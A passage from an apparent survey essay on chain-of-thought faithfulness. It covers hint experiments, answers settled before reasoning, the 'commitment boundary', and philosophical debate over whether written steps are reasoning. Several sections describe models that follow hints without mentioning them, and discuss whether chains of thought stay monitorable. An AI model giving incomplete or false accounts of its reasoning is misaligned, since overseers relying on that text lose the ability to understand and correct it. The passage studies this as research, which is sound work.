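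Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness, and they are right. (Their automatic judge caught only 31% of mentions, but the tests with dots gave similar results when limited to chains containing none of the hint's words.) Barez and colleagues now accept that tests with hints can overstate the problem, and they class the model's account in the addition case as incomplete rather than false. Even that seems too generous if nothing in the network carried a one. They also have evidence that doesn't involve hints. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16, when it is 13, and then use 13 in the next line without comment, so some calculation missing from the text has corrected the mistake.

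### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model has chosen an answer before it writes anything, its chain of thought may not affect that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers chosen this early in five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, for example whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone contains an anachronism.

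The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations for "yes" answers and for "no" answers across 500 training questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They checked whether the activations for new questions pointed in that direction. The scores below give the chance that a random "yes" question ranks above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

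| Task | Score before any reasoning | Average gain in accuracy from writing steps | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behavior | 0.99–1.00 | none | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports events | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 18–40% |

For the first two tasks, the activations predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word. That alone doesn't mean the model had decided, since the question itself can make the answer predictable, as when a sentence puts an iPhone in the Second World War. So the researchers also added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same strength.

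Sometimes the reasoning changed to suit the new answer. One model, when pushed toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated the facts correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted them. But in a sample of 200 changed answers, the automatic judge marked more than half as having both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion. The push also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may sometimes have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision.

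The last column of the table suggests that these answers were not entirely fixed. When Cox and colleagues removed the chain, the models usually gave the same answer. But when the researchers replaced it with a similar chain containing a mistake, the models changed most of their answers about anachronisms, which were among the answers that the activations had predicted best. The models therefore used the text even for answers they could usually reach without it.

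In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested, early activations predicted the answer much less well than in the other models, except on anachronisms. Shifting those activations had hardly more effect than a random shift. Training a model to reason at length may make it do more of its computation in the text.

### The point where the text stops mattering

Reasoning models seem to settle on an answer partway through their chain of thought. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located that point by cutting off the chain after each sentence and making the model answer at once. They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and excluded chains that had not helped.

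A model's confidence in its answer usually jumped in a single step. For GPT-OSS 20B on a set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence where the largest jump happens the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 typically reached it after only 13% to 23% of the chain of thought, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Much of the text after it was hedging and rechecking that didn't change the answer.

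To test the boundary, researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning chains for the 2025 AIME. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left 95% of the answers the same, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it and cut off the rest of the chain.

This is strong evidence that the text before the boundary contributes to the model's answer. The comparison is slightly biased against the text after it, though, because the model still had the intact first part when the researchers corrupted the second, but had no second part to help it recover when they corrupted the first. Also, any check that found a mistake and changed the answer would come before the boundary, because the model would not yet have settled on its final answer. The text after the boundary therefore consists mostly of checks that found no mistakes, but a check can be useful even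 when it finds none. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that this text has no function.

A model's answer can also become correct partway through a chain of reasoning and later become wrong. Dalton therefore measures both the point in each arithmetic chain where a model can first give the correct answer and the point after which its answer stays correct. A single test partway through would not distinguish the two.

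### Easy and hard questions

Whether a text affects the answer and whether it truly describes how the model got there are separate matters, so there are four possibilities:

| | The account is accurate | The account is incomplete or false |
|---|---|---|
| **The text affects the answer** | A model writes the order of five cups after each swap and uses it for the next | A professor's hint leads a model to write an argument for B, which moves it toward B without mentioning the professor |
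| **The text is idle** | A model has already spotted the iPhone at Iwo Jima, and then writes that iPhones didn't exist yet | A model adds 36 and 59 by several parallel paths, and then says that it carried the one |

A single chain of reasoning can fall into more than one category. Its first half may work out the answer but leave out a hint, while its second half is written as if the answer were still in doubt.

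Easy questions tend to fall in the bottom row, because the model can find the answer without writing. The text may be accurate, but the answer would be the same if it weren't. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the early activations were least informative for logical deduction, where writing steps helped most. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because writing steps helped almost as much and the early activations were still good predictors.

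Models tend to rely more on their written reasoning when questions are hard. The theorems on written steps imply that if a task needs more successive steps than the network has layers, the intermediate results have to go through the text. GPT-OSS 20B's chains were more than twice as long when the model had confidently considered a wrong answer along the way, which suggests that it was using the text to choose between answers. But Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the task's difficulty.

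Harder tasks make a model more dependent on its written reasoning, but they do less to make that reasoning complete. A model that needs to write out a long proof can still omit the hint it used to decide what to prove. A hint is harder to hide when using it takes work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with such hints and found that whether a model needed written steps to follow one depended on both the model and the task. Even when a model could have followed a hint without written steps, it usually wrote about the hint. For every combination of model and hint type, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. Whether models mention hints therefore seems to depend on their habits as well as their limits, and further training could change those habits.

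Which questions count as easy also changes as models improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which GPT-6 Astra fails half the time without writing any steps. That length is probably roughly 15 to 40 minutes, far longer than for earlier models. Multiplying 47 by 36 takes a person much less time than that, so a chain of thought for it could easily play no part in producing the answer. But in discussing the estimate, its authors note that Astra still does badly without written steps on some shorter puzzles, such as sudoku. The time a problem takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs written steps.

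## Whether a language model's written steps count as thinking

The 2022 paper that made chains of thought popular has "reasoning" in its title. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper's text puts the word in quotation marks and leaves open whether the network is really reasoning. People still disagree about whether it is, partly because they mean different things by the word.

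In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how widely definitions of reasoning vary. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that someone reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. If a model has no beliefs, it can't do this, whatever it writes. Less demanding accounts require only that a system follow general procedures. On these accounts, a network that has only learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" doesn't reason, but one that applies the same rule whatever the subject may. Language models seem to have a general procedure for syllogisms, though their knowledge of the world can override it, much as a believable conclusion can mislead a person.

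None of these definitions mentions writing. A model could reason without writing anything, or write a great deal without reasoning.

### Reasoning in the activations

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should look for a model's reasoning mainly in its changing activations. Two rival views are that the reasoning is mainly in the meaning of the written text, and that only the amount of step-by-step computation matters, whatever its form. Wang calls the text a "partial interface" because it sometimes reports a result already reached in the activations and sometimes changes that result.

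There is good evidence that a model's activations can carry a step that its text leaves out. When Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", but a feature for Texas became active while it computed the answer. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

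Wang says the case for the written text would need experiments that change its meaning while keeping the amount of successive computation the same. This is hard with an ordinary transformer, which needs the text to take those successive steps. When He and colleagues replaced chains with filler, they removed both the meaning and the extra steps. A fairer test might train a model to write the same steps in an arbitrary code and see whether it does just as well.

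Wang allows exceptions, such as systems that pass the written steps to a separate program, which computes the answer from them. In these systems, the text is part of the reasoning. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps looks like another exception, though here the model uses its text without an engineer having to force it to. Wang's view is therefore a sensible starting point for questions that a model can answer within its layers, but a poor one for long serial problems.

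### Reasoning by imitation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that a model can reason without understanding anything. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information by one's own intellectual abilities, and they think behavior alone can be enough. Models learn to imitate people thinking out loud, then use what they have written to correct themselves. People also reason by methods they have copied and don't fully understand, as many children do with long division. Kempt and Lavie accept that such reasoning is brittle and prone to common-sense errors.

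They also consider whether a chain of thought puts hidden symbolic reasoning into words. They doubt it, because the model would have to match words accurately to its own computation, and they see little reason to think models can do this.

Their definition makes it easy to say that models reason. But a model that solved the problem without writing anything would also count, so the definition can't be used to determine whether the text is part of the reasoning.

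Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want people to call the text "intermediate tokens" instead of thoughts or reasoning traces. They agree that it improves answers, but deny that users can rely on it to see how the model reached its answer. They set aside whether it resembles human reasoning. They cite the experiments with corrupted traces and a study in which one model learned from another's text. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces improved the learner's accuracy most, but people rated them the least interpretable. In another of their studies, people who saw a model's traces were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

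Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. A transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when the "maze" was an open space with no walls in the way. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match between human and machine effort. The two findings are compatible because Kambhampati and colleagues accept that length can track difficulty on problems like those in training, and say that it stops doing so on unfamiliar ones.

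The best-known target of Kambhampati and colleagues is the "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers noticed in R1's text. A person says "aha" when something has suddenly changed in her mind, but they argue that a model has no such internal state and that its next run differs from the last only by one extra token. The word does add only a token to the input, but the network may have produced it because it detected a mistake while processing the earlier tokens. Models' confidence in an answer often jumps at a single sentence. We would have to look at the activations to find out whether a particular "aha" marks such a change.

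Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the text as an addition to the prompt that only has to make a correct answer more likely. That description fits the cups example, but it leaves out that the text helps because it records where the cups are. They have a strong case against using the text as an explanation for users. The text could still be part of the reasoning, just as a mathematician's scratch work is part of their reasoning even though it may be useless to everyone else.

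### A voice for a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks "whether a language model reasons" may be the wrong question. A model trained only to predict text blends the voices of millions of writers and lacks lasting memories, stable goals and senses. Buckner suggests using it as one part of a larger system, where it could do some of what inner speech does for a person.

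Google's Inner Monologue robot was an early example. Separate components described the scene and checked whether each action had worked. They added their findings, in English, to a shared prompt that a language model used to plan the next action. When the system received a hint that a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

This is close to a machine version of Carruthers's theory of modules. We know that English sentences combine the outputs of the robot's specialized systems because engineers connected them that way. The robot shows that such an arrangement can work, but not that brains use it. Buckner's evidence about people includes the blue-wall room experiment, where clearer instructions later removed most of the effect of repeating speech.

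In another example, a program had a language model propose ways of combining four numbers to make 24, and dropped the hopeless ones. The system solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with about 7% for GPT-4 alone. Much of the improvement came from the program that organized the search. Buckner doesn't claim that all reasoning uses inner speech, since people who report little of it can still reason.

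### What each position would require

The communicative conception holds of a language model only if its activations carry the reasoning and the text just passes it on. The Texas feature fits this well. So does the way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet, where a representation of the rhyming word becomes active before the model writes the words that lead up to it, similar to how Levelt's speaker has a message before a sentence. Neither finding shows that the activations have the sentence-like structure of Mentalese.

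The view that thinking is done in sentences requires more. By Carruthers's test, the written order of the cups is part of the reasoning if nothing else could stand in for it. The activations in the upper layers may also carry the latest order, but the lower layers can't use them for the next swap, so the written order passes. (Carruthers was writing about conscious thinking, but the test doesn't depend on consciousness.)

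His theory of modules would require a system whose specialized parts combine their results only in text. The robot has such parts, but a single transformer probably doesn't, because each layer can use what the layers below computed for all the earlier tokens. To answer the Dallas question, the model combines two facts without writing any intermediate step.

The view of words as tools requires the least of a model, because the text only has to store something that the model uses later. Frankish's idea of sentences as commitments requires a system that keeps to what it has accepted. Buckner describes chatbots that switch back and forth between opinions whenever a user objects, although newer systems may be steadier. A written plan can guide a model's later steps, but this may be because the model can still read the plan. To show commitment, a model would have to keep to the plan even when later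 text made it easy to abandon.

### How far the comparison with people goes

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares hidden chains of thought to a person's inner monologue. Both can help produce an answer without being shared with the listener, but there are large differences between them.

A model learns to write its steps from human text, so "hmm" and "wait" may only copy what people write when they are stuck. Copying doesn't make the words useless, since on Vygotsky's account children also learn to talk to themselves from other people. The bigger difference is that a baby sees, acts and probably thinks before it has any words, whereas a model trained on text gets its concepts from language. Even if the model reasons in activations, English may shape its reasoning much more than it shapes a person's.

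The evidence from aphasia also has no clear equivalent in models, because it depends on people having a language network separate from their reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such a division in five models. For each of ten tasks, they identified a circuit, a small part of the network that was enough to do the task. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and five its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different tasks about form, so there was no single language network. However, a circuit for one task about form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, which suggests some separation.

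Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied to language models the method brain researchers use to find the language network. Disabling the units it identified for mathematics often harmed reasoning about other people's minds more than disabling the units it identified for that reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do develop specialized modules, so the question is still open. Deleting a model's chain of thought is a poor imitation of aphasia, because the model can still read the question and write the answer.

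Another difference is that a model rereads its own tokens exactly, while a person has to keep repeating a number to hold on to its sound. A model's text is more like written notes, except that a person who crosses out a line may still remember it. If an experimenter deletes a sentence from a model's text, along with the activations stored for it, the model continues as if the sentence had never been there. If the experimenter inserts a sentence, the model has no separate memory of having written something else. In this respect, a model depends on its text more than a person depends on inner speech.

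### Text trained to accompany a process

Šekrst and Geld argue that training a system to produce even fluent sentences alongside a computation does not make those sentences reports of the computation if the training rewards something other than their truth.

Their main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns an activation into an English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The first copy might describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the part about the words is enough for the second copy to reconstruct the activation, the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reward. To check that part, researchers would have to change the activation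 and see whether the model stopped softening bad news.

Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in chains of thought, because training usually rewards a correct answer rather than an accurate account of how the model found it. They draw on Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which describes a chain of thought as text that a model produces after its computation, alongside it, or only partly through it.

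This is a good argument about what we can infer from the text, but it doesn't show that the text is false. Šekrst accepts that a chain of thought can match the computation by accident. If a model wrote "Dallas is in Texas, the capital of Texas is Austin", it would describe its steps correctly, even if nothing in the network had examined the activations to identify them. Šekrst worries that such a match could disappear as soon as training rewarded something else.

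The argument also applies to some sentences much more than others. "D E A B C" describes the cups. If the answer depends on that line, rewarding correct answers also favors getting the line right. "I noticed a mistake and checked it another way" describes the model's own processing, and it could be false even when every calculation is correct. So written steps can be part of the reasoning without being reports of it. Šekrst goes too far in saying that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning, since open reasoning models did far worse on hard mathematics when researchers removed their chains of thought.

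### Words as evidence about a model's mind

If someone tells you that cilantro tastes like soap to her, you will probably believe her. Šekrst and Geld use this example to explain that we trust such reports because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If she adds that the cilantro was why she left the restaurant early, that claim calls for more caution, because people are often wrong about causes.

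A model's statements about itself have no such record to support them. Šekrst and Geld count a statement such as "I'm unsure about this" as evidence of a state only if the state produced the words and the words are about that state. Learning from human text makes this harder to establish, since a model could write "I'm unsure" just because people write it in similar places.

Researchers can test whether a model's words reflect its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the words change to match. Šekrst describes experiments in which Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations. Some models could sometimes notice and name the concept, but models also confidently reported concepts that nobody had inserted. Some of their statements about themselves may therefore rest on real access to their activations, but we can't tell which ones by reading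 them.

Whether a model is conscious is a separate question, because a system might reason in text, and even describe its activations accurately, without experiencing anything. Šekrst connects chains of thought with narrative theories of consciousness, on which conscious experience partly consists of a story the brain constructs about itself without full access to its own workings. An unfaithful chain of thought somewhat resembles such a story, and training a model to be faithful might remove the resemblance. But unconscious devices, such as a stuck fuel gauge, can also misreport their state, and Šekrst says that unfaithfulness is not by itself evidence of consciousness.
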